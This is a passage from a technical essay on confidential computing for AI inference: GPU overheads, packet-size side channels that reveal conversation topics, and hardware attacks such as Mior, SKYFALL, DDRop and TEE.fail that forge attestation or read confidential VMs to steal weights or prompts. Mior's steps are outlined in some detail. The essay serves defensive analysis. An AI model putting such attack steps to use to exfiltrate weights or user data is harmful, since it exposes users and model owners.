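| One GPU, standard SGLang | 34–39% | Copying each new token back to the CPU |
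| One GPU, standard vLLM, small batch | 33% | Launching operations on the GPU |
| Four GPUs, long replies | 1.5% | NVLink encryption |
| Eight GPUs, long replies | About 3% | NVLink encryption |
| Eight GPUs, 256-token replies | 14% | NVLink encryption while reading the prompt |

SGLang is an open-source inference server, like vLLM. Its standard version copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy has to finish first, so the GPU waits. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread was the main change that removed almost all of the slowdown.

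vLLM slows down in confidential mode because each operation the CPU launches on the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer to launch. The server needs about 185 launches for each step, in which it generates one token for every active request. This adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise take 4.5 milliseconds. Encryption used only 0.5% of the processor's time. CUDA graphs, a feature that lets developers bundle many launches into one, reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

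Asad and Grunseid attribute the measured 12-microsecond delay to the encrypted command path to the GSP. This explanation is uncertain, because Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, which CUDA rarely calls after set-up. Launches may use another encrypted route.

With several GPUs, NVLink encryption becomes the main source of overhead. The GPUs exchange large amounts of data while reading the prompt, then much less for each token of the reply, so a longer reply spreads the initial overhead over more tokens. In single runs on eight GPUs, the performance loss fell from 14% with 256-token replies to about 1% with 2,048-token replies, though single runs can vary by about two percentage points. Repeated runs gave a more reliable figure of 3%.

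NVIDIA's own 2026 tests on Blackwell Ultra agree fairly well. The largest loss, 7.5%, came with 1,024-token prompts and 128 simultaneous requests. With 8,192-token prompts, the loss stayed between 1.0% and 3.6%. NVIDIA says launch delays often cause more of the loss than reduced bandwidth between the CPU and the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of 4% to 8% on the older H100 and found that they shrank as batches and prompts grew.

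### What encrypted replies reveal

Encryption hides a message's contents but usually not its approximate length. Many assistants send their answers a few words at a time, so an observer can see the sizes of the encrypted packets and the time between them. The host can see these too, because it carries the confidential VM's network traffic.

*NetEcho* (2025) explains how an attacker can use this series. If each packet holds one token, the packet's size shows roughly how many characters the token has. If a packet holds several, the attacker can estimate how many from the timing, because models generate tokens at a fairly steady rate. Token lengths reveal much less than the text itself, but they narrow down what it could be.

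An attacker may need to know only the topic of a conversation. *Whisper Leak* (2025) trained classifiers on packet sizes and timings to distinguish conversations about a chosen subject from other traffic, and described the weakness as industry-wide. Someone watching the connection in the medical example might therefore learn, without decrypting anything, that the user was asking about an illness.

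Another customer on the same server may also be able to learn something about a conversation, because tenants with separate GPUs still share the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a timing channel between GPUs that runs through this memory.

A service can hide packet sizes by padding every packet to the same length, and timing by sending packets at fixed intervals. These measures slow replies or use more bandwidth, and they protect only the network connection. The GPU still returns each new token through the bounce buffer, where the host can see that a transfer took place. With one active user, the host could probably count the tokens in the reply even if the network traffic were uniform. Serving many users in the same batch would make it harder to tell how many tokens each one received.

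## Whether the host processor must be trusted

The confidential VM handles the prompts, the weights and the session keys in plaintext, so encrypting its link to the GPU does little to protect them from an attacker who can read the VM. Gu and colleagues therefore list attacks on the VM first among the ways to break GPU confidential computing. They cite eight papers on flaws in AMD's confidential VMs and four on flaws in Intel's, all from 2022 to 2026.

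A malicious host can use a flaw in its processor to read the VM's memory while it serves users, exposing their prompts and the keys that encrypt the GPU traffic. Some flaws also let the host forge an attestation report, which is worse for the model owner. The host can start its own VM with a program that copies the weights to disk, then forge a report showing the measurement of the approved image. The key manager then releases the key that decrypts the weights. A genuine GPU attached to that VM passes all of NVIDIA's checks, because nothing is wrong with the GPU. An attacker can steal the model this way with any one vulnerable server, but getting a particular user's prompts requires a vulnerable server that handles that user's requests.

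### The firmware behind a confidential VM

On Intel's chips, the TDX module does most of the work of isolating confidential virtual machines. This software runs on the main processor cores in a mode the hypervisor can't enter. It is a substantial program, and the November 2026 edition of its base specification, which replaced one from May, is 221 pages long (Intel, 2026).

AMD gives much of the equivalent work to the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip with its own firmware. It launches confidential VMs, signs their attestation reports and sets up the page-ownership table, which AMD calls the Reverse Map Table (RMP). Both companies' processors also depend on microcode, the patchable low-level code they use to carry out more complicated instructions. The operator installs the updates to all of this code.

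The RMP sits in ordinary memory and relies on its own entries to protect it from the hypervisor, so it can't protect itself until those entries exist. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) call this a Catch-22 in *RMPocalypse*. AMD's solution is to have the Secure Processor fill in the table while the hardware blocks all other writes to it. *RMPocalypse* reports a gap in that block on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, AMD's last three processor designs for servers. Overwriting eight bytes during set-up was enough to compromise the whole table. The researchers used the compromised table to forge attestation values, switch on debugging, and read and write the memory of confidential VMs.

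### Misrouting the Secure Processor's writes

The Secure Processor reaches main memory over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip. The host configures some of the routing on that network, and a research group at ETH Zurich has repeatedly exploited this to attack AMD processors.

In *Fabricked* (2026), the server's boot firmware changes the routing rules for device memory, which take precedence over the rules for main memory. The Secure Processor's writes are then misrouted, which leaves the RMP corrupted. In *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the hypervisor moves the addresses of internal devices, such as the power management controller, so that the Secure Processor writes the attacker's values to them.

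The group's latest attack is Mior, which XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes as software-only. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), it works like this:

1. The attacker modifies the boot firmware so that it leaves the chip's memory-routing settings unlocked.
2. While SEV-SNP is starting, the attacker redirects the Secure Processor's writes from main memory to the memory of a graphics card.
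3. The Secure Processor apparently reads the values back to check them. The card returns what it received, so start-up finishes without an error.
4. Part of the real RMP, including the entry that protects the table itself, remains uninitialised, and the hypervisor can now rewrite it.
5. The hypervisor enables debugging on a VM whose owner had disabled it, and uses the Secure Processor's own debug commands to read and write the VM's memory.

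The first test succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the researchers copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, which then produced signed reports describing the harmless image. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory.

The Mior attack requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. AMD's threat model already gives the attacker the first two, and a server rented out for inference has many PCIe devices. The researchers ran the attack on one chip, an EPYC 9135 of the Zen 5 generation. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected, but they had no machine from either generation on which they could change the boot firmware.

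AMD had already repaired the flaw behind *Fabricked*, but the researchers say that Mior is unrelated to that repair, so there was still another way to misdirect writes. The underlying weakness is that a hostile host can influence where a trusted component's writes end up, and Mior is probably not the last attack to exploit it.

### Leftovers in the cache

SKYFALL, which became public in the same week of November 2026, reads data that a confidential VM has left in the processor's cache (the small, fast memory next to each core) and doesn't touch the RMP.

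An AMD core saves time by predicting which of several cache slots holds the data it needs. The prediction uses a short hash of the address, and different addresses can have the same hash. *SKYFALL* found that the processor computes these hashes for physical and internal addresses as well as for the virtual addresses that programs use. An attacker can therefore pick an address of their own whose hash matches that of a protected one. The core then briefly uses the protected value, and the attacker recovers it from tiny differences in instruction timing. AMD had disclosed the timing leak in July 2025, but its mitigations left gaps.

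The hypervisor gets a VM's data into the cache by deliberately making the VM fail to start. By then the processor has cached part of the VM's saved state, and it skips the usual clean-up. The Hacker News reports that researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. They made the key easier to recover by changing the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker would have to use a known technique to step through the VM almost one instruction at a time until the key appeared. The keys for the GPU link presumably pass through registers too, though the researchers did not attack a VM with a GPU.

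*SKYFALL* also recovered decrypted microcode patches. AMD encrypts these patches, so this is another case in which someone who controls the machine could read code that a chip maker tried to keep secret.

StackWarp, a third recent attack on AMD, changes the VM's stack pointer without reading the VM's plaintext. The stack pointer marks where a running program keeps its temporary data and return addresses. The attacker runs code on the other hardware thread of the VM's core, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD* (2026), and can divert the program or corrupt its data by shifting the pointer at the right moment. The researchers recovered an RSA-2048 private key from one faulty signature, got past password checks and ran code in the VM's kernel. CISPA, the German research centre where Ruiyi Zhang and colleagues found the flaw, lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected.

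On an unpatched AMD chip, a software attack alone can be enough to extract the kind of private key that many attested TLS schemes depend on.

### Intel's migration software

Researchers have published fewer breaks of Intel's chips, but that may be because they have studied those chips less. Kovacs (2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software on November 11 in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*. In its summary of that report, also titled *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, the security company OffSeq (2026) says three of the flaws are in MigTD and one of those three could allow remote code execution.

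MigTD is a small confidential VM that helps move other confidential VMs between servers. It checks that the destination is genuine and passes on the key that protects the VM in transit. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026), one of the flaws lets an attacker bypass authentication by spoofing and has a severity of 9.3 out of 10. An attacker who could pose as a legitimate destination might receive the VM, including its prompts and keys. Intel has released patches. The flaws are in add-on software, not in the processor's isolation, so a VM that its owner has barred from migrating should not depend on the faulty code.

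Another recently reported weakness in TDX is unlikely to be patched. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to a paper that researchers had shared with the company, describes a way to observe which pages and cache lines an Intel confidential VM accesses. AMD usually advises avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets. That is hard to do in a tokeniser, which looks up pieces of the prompt in a table, because the parts of the table it accesses depend on what the user wrote.

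### Finding out whether the fix is installed

| Attack | What the host gains | Affected chips | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fabricked* | Forged reports, debug access | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Platform firmware, November and December 2025 |
| StackWarp | Control of the VM's programs | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
| Mior | Forged reports, debug access | Shown on Zen 5; Zen 3 and 4 untested | SEV firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
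| SKYFALL | Register contents and some memory | EPYC | Microcode, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| MigTD flaws | Higher privileges, possibly code execution | Intel machines that use MigTD | New MigTD software, November 2026 |

All the AMD fixes need new firmware or microcode. AMD sends platform firmware to the server makers, who put it in a BIOS update that the operator then has to install. The customer can't do any of this and has to rely on the attestation report to learn whether it has been done.

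AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the attestation report values that show whether a server has been repaired against the attack in *Fabricked*. The SNP firmware version must be at least 0x1C on an EPYC 8004 or 9004, and at least 0x5 on a 9005. A model owner can put these minimums in the key release policy so that unrepaired servers no longer get the key. On the EPYC 7003, the verifier must require a version of at least 0x1D and also check a separate mitigation bit.

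AMD's bulletin describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products, but its list of fixes goes back to the Zen 3 generation. AMD rated the severity at 5.9, on the assumption that the flaw harms integrity and not confidentiality. That rating seems too low for an attack that can forge the report on which key release depends.

Version numbers don't always show whether a server has been fixed. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack on the Secure Processor that requires physical access. A bit in the attestation report's platform information indicates the fix. On the EPYC 7003, the boot loader's version number did not change, so a verifier that compares only version numbers could not tell a repaired server from an unrepaired one. In May, AMD (2026) also disclosed a missing register lock that might let a host administrator run code on the Secure Processor without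 physical access, and again referred customers to their server makers.

AMD released firmware that fixed *Fabricked* in November and December 2025 but did not publish the bulletin until April 14, 2026. Customers who raised the minimum firmware version they accepted with each release were therefore protected months earlier than those who waited for the bulletin. Before a fix exists, no policy can distinguish a safe server from an attacked one.

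Mior's forgery replaced the VM's measurement, but genuine firmware still signed the report, so requiring a minimum firmware version should stop the attack once repaired firmware is available. That defense depends on the reported version being accurate. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) used an automated protocol-checking tool and found that a cloud provider could convince a third party that a VM was running on up-to-date firmware when it wasn't. The paper's suggested changes to AMD's design would let outsiders detect when a VM had moved to a vulnerable machine. Until customers can detect such a move, forbidding migration is a sensible precaution on AMD as well as on Intel.

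### Earlier designs that trusted the accelerator

If the prompt and weights went to the accelerator encrypted, and only the accelerator could decrypt them, every attack in the table above would yield only ciphertext. Researchers have been working towards this since before NVIDIA had a confidential mode.

Graviton (2018) proposed changing the GPU's command processor, the unit that accepts work from the host. Gu and colleagues note that its designers could evaluate it only by emulation, because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary. The comparison table in *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) lists Intel SGX on the host as trusted in Graviton and the GPU driver as untrusted, so people who describe Graviton as needing no trusted host processor are only partly right. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel is replacing SGX with TDX.

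The 2023 extensions to Graphcore's IPU, an AI chip, removed the need to trust the host processor. A special compiler, running in a clean environment, turns the model into an encrypted and authenticated program that goes straight to the device. Dhar and colleagues object that the design requires extensive hardware changes and rules out the interactive way developers usually use frameworks such as PyTorch.

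Their own design, ASCEND-CC, came from Huawei's research centre in Zurich and ETH Zurich. It runs on an existing chip, Huawei's Ascend 910A, an accelerator of the type called a neural processing unit (NPU). They changed the firmware but not the hardware. The host keeps its usual job of preparing the work, and the NPU protects itself in stages:

1. The NPU boots firmware that Huawei has signed, and proves this to the model owner and the user. Each then sets up an encrypted channel to it.
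2. The host copies the encrypted model and data into the NPU's memory.
3. The firmware removes the mappings through which the host can reach that memory, and only then decrypts the contents.
4. It checks the list of operations that the host has submitted, along with the code for each.
5. It runs the model, encrypts the results and gives the host access to the ciphertext.

Step 4 is necessary because encryption alone doesn't stop a malicious host from adding an operation to the list, such as one that copies the decrypted weights back to main memory. In NVIDIA's design, the session keys already prevent this.

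ASCEND-CC slowed a forward pass by 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and by 0.028% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, both with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. These slowdowns are small, but they were measured on one NPU serving one tenant, and the researchers excluded side channels. They chose a single tenant deliberately, arguing that language models fill the device anyway. Llama-2-13B ran out of the card's 32 gigabytes of memory once its input exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

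These remained research designs, and the industry instead built systems that trust the host processor. NVIDIA, with the first commercial confidential GPU, and Google, with its TPU service, both kept confidential VMs on the processor. Trusted device access will make the processor and the GPU depend on each other even more.

### What moves into the accelerator

Dhar and colleagues argue for removing the host from the TCB mainly because a confidential VM brings in its whole operating system, along with the processor and its firmware. That is true, but other components would have to take over some of the work these do.

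ASCEND-CC gives much of the security work to the NPU's control processor, a general-purpose Arm-based core that boots a minimal Linux kernel. Trusting only the NPU therefore still means trusting an operating system. The firmware has to hold keys for two parties who distrust each other, manage the memory mappings and check whether a list of operations is legitimate. A bug in any of these functions could expose everything, as a bug in AMD's Secure Processor can now.

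Tokenisation is harder to place, because a host that can't read the prompt can't split it into tokens. The user's device could do it, but the model owner would have to give every user the tokeniser, and a private system prompt would have to reach the accelerator separately and be joined to the user's text there. The accelerator's general-purpose cores could also tokenise the prompt, but this would add a text parser to the firmware and expose it to whatever users type.

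An untrusted host also complicates scheduling. An inference server gets much of its speed from running many users' requests together and reusing the KV cache for prompts that begin the same way. An untrusted host could still queue encrypted requests by size, but it couldn't tell which prompts share a beginning. The accelerator would also have to hold a key for each user and keep their caches separate. ASCEND-CC avoids these problems because its design is single-tenant.

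A model too large for one accelerator has to run on several that are networked together. In NVIDIA's design, the VM can check all eight GPUs before it sends them anything. Without a VM, the accelerators would have to attest one another and agree on keys themselves, and the user would need a way to check that the whole group was genuine.

### Fewer components, more closed code

Whether removing the host processor from the trusted computing base is an improvement depends on who has examined the code that takes over its work. Outsiders know Intel's TDX module, the Linux kernel and vLLM much better than they know NVIDIA's GPU firmware. If NVIDIA moved key handling, tokenisation and scheduling into that firmware, there would be fewer trusted components, but outsiders could inspect less of their code. Users who accept the chip makers' word would benefit, but those who trust only inspectable code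 would be worse off unless NVIDIA also published the firmware.

The record of attacks on AMD processors is still a fair reason to try to remove the need to trust the host processor. AMD's isolation has failed several times in two years against attackers that the threat model clearly covers. Physical attacks, such as the interposer attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), have also defeated it.

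A partial version that protects only the weights would avoid most of the difficulties, because weights don't need tokenising or scheduling and cross to the accelerator only once, at start-up. The model owner could release their key directly to an accelerator that checks its own operations, while a confidential VM handled the prompts. A break like Mior would then expose users' prompts but not the weights. This would help the model owner, who could otherwise lose the whole model to a single vulnerable server, but not the user with the medical letter.

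## Whether an operator with physical access can be kept out

Vendors sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, but the provider owns the building and every machine in it. Schneier accepts that the latest attacks on server memory need physical access, but says this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves [TEEs] are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues answer the same objection to their own attack by noting that the technology is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider".

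The chip makers' threat models exclude these attacks, so the dispute is partly about how their products are advertised. It is also about cost, because an exclusion matters little if hardly anyone can afford the attack. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite earlier research that put the equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000.

### Encrypted memory without freshness

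A server processor encrypts each block of a confidential VM's memory with the VM's key and the block's physical address:

*ciphertext* = E(*key*, *address*, *plaintext*)

Intel (2022) explains that using the address gives each block a different effective key, so ciphertext moved to another address decrypts to garbage. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so if the VM writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is identical. This deterministic encryption lets someone who watches the memory bus recognise a value they have seen before without decrypting it.

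The formula also doesn't guarantee freshness, meaning that the processor reads the data it last wrote. Suppose a block holds a user's permission, first "allow" and later "deny". Anyone who can put the old ciphertext back at the same address restores "allow", and the processor decrypts it without an error. AMD's page-ownership table stops the hypervisor from doing this in software, but a device on the memory bus bypasses the table.

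On PCs, Intel's older TEE, SGX, varied the encryption with every write, and *TEE Anchor* credits this with resisting the kind of attack that now works on servers. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this design on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

Detecting old data takes more work as memory grows, because the processor needs a record of which version of each block is current. If it keeps an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, the counters take up an eighth as much space as the data. That is far too much for the chip, so they have to be stored in the same exposed memory. An attacker could replay them too, unless the processor protects them with a second layer of counters, that layer with a third, and so on until a layer is a single block, which the chip can hold. With eight counters per block, 512 megabytes needs about eight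 layers and a terabyte about twelve. Caching avoids many of the extra checks, but a cache miss can turn one memory read into several.

A month before TEE.fail, the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks exploited the weaker server design on older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM used an interposer that KU Leuven priced at under 50 euros.

### A genuine GPU report from another computer

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers. They assembled an interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The device only monitors the memory bus, and the attacker must also control the host's operating system. Reported times for the attack range from three minutes, in Schneier's post, to about fifteen.

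When software signs a message, it looks up values in a table, and pieces of the private key determine which entries it fetches. The researchers first learned what each entry looked like when encrypted. They then watched which ciphertexts the processor fetched during a single signature and worked out the key from the sequence.

On Intel machines, they used this to extract the key of a small Intel-signed program that certifies the keys used for all SGX and TDX attestation on a server. Intel's service rated the machine they attacked as fully up to date. With the extracted key, they could sign a report containing any measurements, on any computer, without a TEE.

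The attack also defeated GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. A remote user relies on the processor's report to link the two chips, so a forged report removes that link. The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran two applications without any TEE protection, one of them a front end for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation. They were built on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running containers in TDX.

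The user's laptop would check both reports, find nothing wrong, and send the medical letter to a server where the operator could read it. As with the forged AMD reports, a key manager could also release the key to the weights. The operator can remove the interposer after stealing the signing key, because the key works until Intel learns of the theft and revokes it.

The researchers also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 server. OpenSSL's signing code ran in constant time, as AMD usually advises to prevent side channels, but this didn't protect the keys. Ciphertext hiding didn't help either, because it stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext but doesn't stop a device on the bus.

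### Writes that disappear

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, interferes with memory rather than passively observing its traffic. The interposer makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it, so the old contents remain. Because memory has no freshness protection, the processor later decrypts those contents and continues running.

The parts for a DDRop interposer cost $159 per device when ordered for ten, not counting research or assembly labour. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory bus to suit second-hand laboratory equipment, and a customer or administrator might notice the slowdown, whereas DDRop runs at full speed. The attacker needs one brief visit to install it and can do everything else in software,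 provided they also control the hypervisor and the boot firmware.

DDRop can make confidential VMs use stale data on both Intel and AMD servers, but its most serious results are on Intel TDX. When Intel's trusted firmware creates a new table that maps a VM's memory, it first fills the table with empty entries. The researchers dropped those writes, so the table kept contents they had prepared earlier. A VM under their control could then reach any physical address in the server.

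They used this access in two ways:

- **Reading a victim's memory.** The attacker overwrites the part of the victim VM's settings that includes its debug flag. The overwritten data decrypts to random bits, because the victim's key is different, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. If attempts are independent, five would succeed about 97% of the time. The hypervisor can then copy the VM's memory in plaintext and put the original settings back. The VM keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change.
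- **Forging a launch measurement.** The attacker starts a VM with a backdoor and replaces its recorded measurement with that of an approved image. Intel's firmware then signs a valid report containing the false value.

Intel TDX has two memory-protection modes, logical integrity and cryptographic integrity. The researchers read victims' memory only in logical mode, the default. Cryptographic mode blocks that attack because it detects changes made under another VM's key. It doesn't block the forged measurement, because the attacker makes that change to their own VM under its own key. Cryptographic mode therefore helps users much more than model owners, since one forged measurement may be enough to obtain the weights.

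### What the vendors reply

Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025), AMD's bulletin and NVIDIA's deployment guide all leave interposers out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update can't change the memory-encryption engine, so servers already in use will remain vulnerable until they are replaced.

Cloud providers rely on the physical security of their data centres to prevent this kind of attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes a Google data centre with armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control, and calls Amazon's and Microsoft's sites comparable. Anyone attaching an interposer there would have to bring the device in, open a live server and leave without a colleague noticing. The post argues that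 the attack would be hard to keep secret because so many people would know or see something.

This defence has some merit, because confidential computing greatly reduces the number of people who can copy a VM's memory. An administrator on another continent can copy an ordinary VM's memory, but needs a software flaw or someone at the rack to copy a confidential VM's. DDRop, for example, requires both control of the host and physical access, so two people would usually have to work together.

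But this defence relies on the operator, the very party it is meant to keep out. In a poster, Chuang and colleagues tell users to make sure that "they trust their cloud", but a customer who does has less need for the technology. Guards at the operator's site also can't stop an attacker from buying an Intel server, extracting its signing key at home, and using the key to pose as a TEE anywhere. To get the weights, the attacker would still need the encrypted file and a connection to the key manager. An operator has both, and a thief who broke into the model owner's storage might too. A customer whose verifier accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor therefore relies on the physical security of every place such a processor might be.

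### Insiders, shipments and court orders

De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways for an attacker to reach the hardware, and data-centre security covers them unevenly.

Physical security works best against insiders. Cameras, escorts and inspections make it risky for a technician to install a device, and a careful inspection should find one. These measures work less well when the insider's job is to replace memory modules. The rewards can also be high, because a large model costs far more to train than a bribe would cost.

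Data-centre guards can't stop tampering that happens before a machine arrives. The Battering RAM researchers warn, according to SecurityWeek, that someone could alter memory modules during manufacture or shipping. An altered module might look like any other, and staff would install it unknowingly. The attacker would still need to control the host's software later, so this route suits a state or an organised group better than a lone criminal. Operators can reduce the risk by checking parts on arrival, as Apple does for its own servers, but customers can't see whether they do it well.

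Legal compulsion is the hardest case, because a lawful order turns the operator's own staff into the attacker and physical security no longer matters. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* emphasizes national security letters, which are US government demands for records that forbid the recipient from telling the customer. It counts over 11,000 of them in 2023 and suggests that one would probably be enough to get everything. That overstates their reach, because US law limits these letters to certain records, such as subscriber and billing details, and a demand for records isn't an order to install a device on a memory bus. Other legal powers, in the United States or elsewhere, might reach further.

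The post also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they make. If so, a government could demand that the chip maker hand over signing keys and that the operator give it access to the traffic, and it wouldn't need an interposer. Nobody outside the companies can easily check whether they keep the keys.

Some of the people who build confidential computing never aimed to stop every such attack. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential VMs before moving to Apple in 2025, as saying that its purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote a similar standard from the Confidential Computing Consortium, that reading data inside a TEE should no longer be economically or logically viable for the machine's owner. By that standard, the equipment used to be a real obstacle, but at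 $159 it no longer is. The remaining obstacles are the cost of getting access and the damage to the provider's business if the story comes out. Glaze considers that damage a strong deterrent, since one whistleblower could ruin the provider. It deters a company from spying on its own initiative, but is much less likely to deter it from obeying an order that also forbids disclosure.

### Plaintext inside the GPU package

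The interposer attacks all target the server's main memory, but the weights spend most of their time in the GPU's memory, which an H100 doesn't encrypt. Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* explains that each Hopper GPU has one firewall on the PCIe link and a second that stops neighbouring GPUs from reading protected memory over NVLink. Both firewalls control requests that arrive through the chip's normal connections, so neither would stop a probe placed directly on the memory wiring.

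NVIDIA's assumption that nobody will attach such a probe is reasonable if the attacker is a technician. GPU memory has no socket for an interposer, and each of its chip stacks has 1,024 data lines. Someone who opened a package without breaking the GPU and reached a few of those lines would recover only scattered bits of the weights.

The GPU package is less safe against a well-funded operator. Gu and colleagues argue that opening it would probably destroy the chip, but an operator owns thousands of GPUs and can afford to ruin some while practising. Every server that runs a model holds the same weights, so a thief needs to succeed only once. A probe inside the package would also capture unencrypted data, whereas an interposer on main memory captures only ciphertext, from which an attacker has to infer secrets through patterns. The estimated cost of memory attacks has already fallen from $170,000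 to under $1,000, which is a reason to be wary of any argument that rests on difficulty alone.

For now, the GPU package is probably one of the better-protected parts of the machine. An attacker with physical access has easier targets, including the server's main memory and, on eight-GPU Hopper servers, the unencrypted NVLink wiring.

### RAND's top two levels

RAND, an American research organisation, published a report in 2024 that defines five security levels for model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the top two. SL4 is meant to withstand theft attempts by leading cyber-capable institutions and state-sponsored groups, and SL5 attempts by the most capable nation-states. RAND recommends these levels for models with dangerous capabilities, whose theft could do serious harm. At both levels it strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, with three assurances:

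| Assurance | What current products offer |
|---|---|
| The TEE includes protections against physical attacks | Encrypted main memory, which stops someone from reading removed modules but not an interposer |
| The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored inside the TEE | Possible, but hard to keep through a restart on some systems |
| The code inside the TEE is prespecified, audited and signed | Achievable for the serving program; not for the GPU's closed firmware, unless NVIDIA's own review counts |

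Current products don't meet the physical requirement if it has to hold against the attacker SL4 assumes, a state-sponsored group. Encrypted memory protects against a thief who pulls out memory modules, so a vendor could call it a "protection against physical attacks", but Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could build their device. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA exclude that device's attack from what they claim to protect against.

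SL4 is still reachable. A company could put its servers in its own guarded building, vet the staff, inspect the hardware, and use the TEE as an additional barrier to remote attackers. But it can't rent machines from an operator it distrusts and rely on the chips to keep the operator's staff out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also note that owners of such models may want to keep the weights secret from the start of training, even from themselves. They would then have to train inside a TEE as well, or destroy every unencrypted copy once the protected one exists. For SL5, RAND adds a team of experts to search for unknown flaws in all the components involved.

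### Restoring integrity and freshness

The most direct defense against interposers is memory encryption whose output changes with every write and that detects old data. This requires new processors and a design, still to be found, that works for a terabyte of memory without slowing the server too much. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on this and expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. The DDRop results show that Intel's cryptographic integrity mode provides part of this protection.

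A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes a suggestion for a software stopgap, which places a 64-bit counter, with a random starting value, next to every 64 bits of data before the processor encrypts them. Repeated values then produce different ciphertexts, so the attacker's codebook no longer works. Doubling the space is acceptable for a small secret such as a signing key but wasteful for a model, where 16 gigabytes of weights would need 32. The counter also wouldn't stop DDRop, because an old block with an old counter still decrypts correctly.

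### Proving where the machine is

Other proposals leave the hardware as it is and try to show that it stands in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues describe two forms of this. Users can ask for proof that a machine belongs to a known cloud, or they can list individual processors that they know to be in safe places and refuse keys to all others. The Ritual employee's post compares the options available to customers:

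| Scheme | Who vouches for the location | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nitro | Amazon, in the attestation itself | No help against an Amazon insider with physical access |
| Azure confidential VMs | Microsoft, through its certificates | The hardware report measures a layer of Microsoft's software, which outsiders can't match to the published source |
| Google Cloud confidential VMs | Nobody, when the post appeared | The report looks the same as one from a private laboratory |
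| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | Any operator that signs its processors' identifiers | Intel hadn't shipped the tools; no equivalent for AMD |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Human witnesses who check the hardware | Someone has to check each processor |

According to the post, a plain attestation report gives little information about where a machine is. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential VMs, and anyone who runs it on their own Intel server gets an attestation that looks like Google's. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie reports to its own machines.

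Intel's scheme also helps after a theft, because an operator can reset the processor, which gives it a new identifier and ends the old endorsement. Reports forged under the old identity then fail. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) presents a method for cases where the operator can't or won't sign. The method uses a TPM, a security component that records how a machine started, to tie the hardware's identity to the running VM. The alliance plans to adopt this method but hadn't deployed it when the Ritual employee wrote.

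A reader of the post objected that its first half explains why nobody should trust TEEs in a cloud provider's hands, while its second half recommends trusting a few cloud providers. The author replied that the provider's signature rules out attackers who have the machine in their own laboratory, but conceded that it does not protect against governments. Proof of location is therefore useful for stopping attackers from using a server bought for the purpose, but the operator still holds the machine, and the customer must now trust the operator's signature as well.

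### Detecting tampering

Keeping the operator out would require hardware that detects intrusion and destroys its secrets. Hardware security modules, small sealed devices that banks and certificate authorities use to store keys, already do this. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, argues that a processor can't protect a whole system against physical threats without similar mechanisms. They would be awkward on an inference server, because the processor, the memory and eight GPUs would all have to sit behind one sensor, and technicians couldn't replace a faulty memory module without wiping the keys. Soldering the memory to the board would remove the sockets, but another commenter points out that attestation can't show a customer that the memory is soldered.

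Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon, but the product appears to be Versal Gen 2, a line of reconfigurable chips, rather than the EPYC processors that run confidential VMs.

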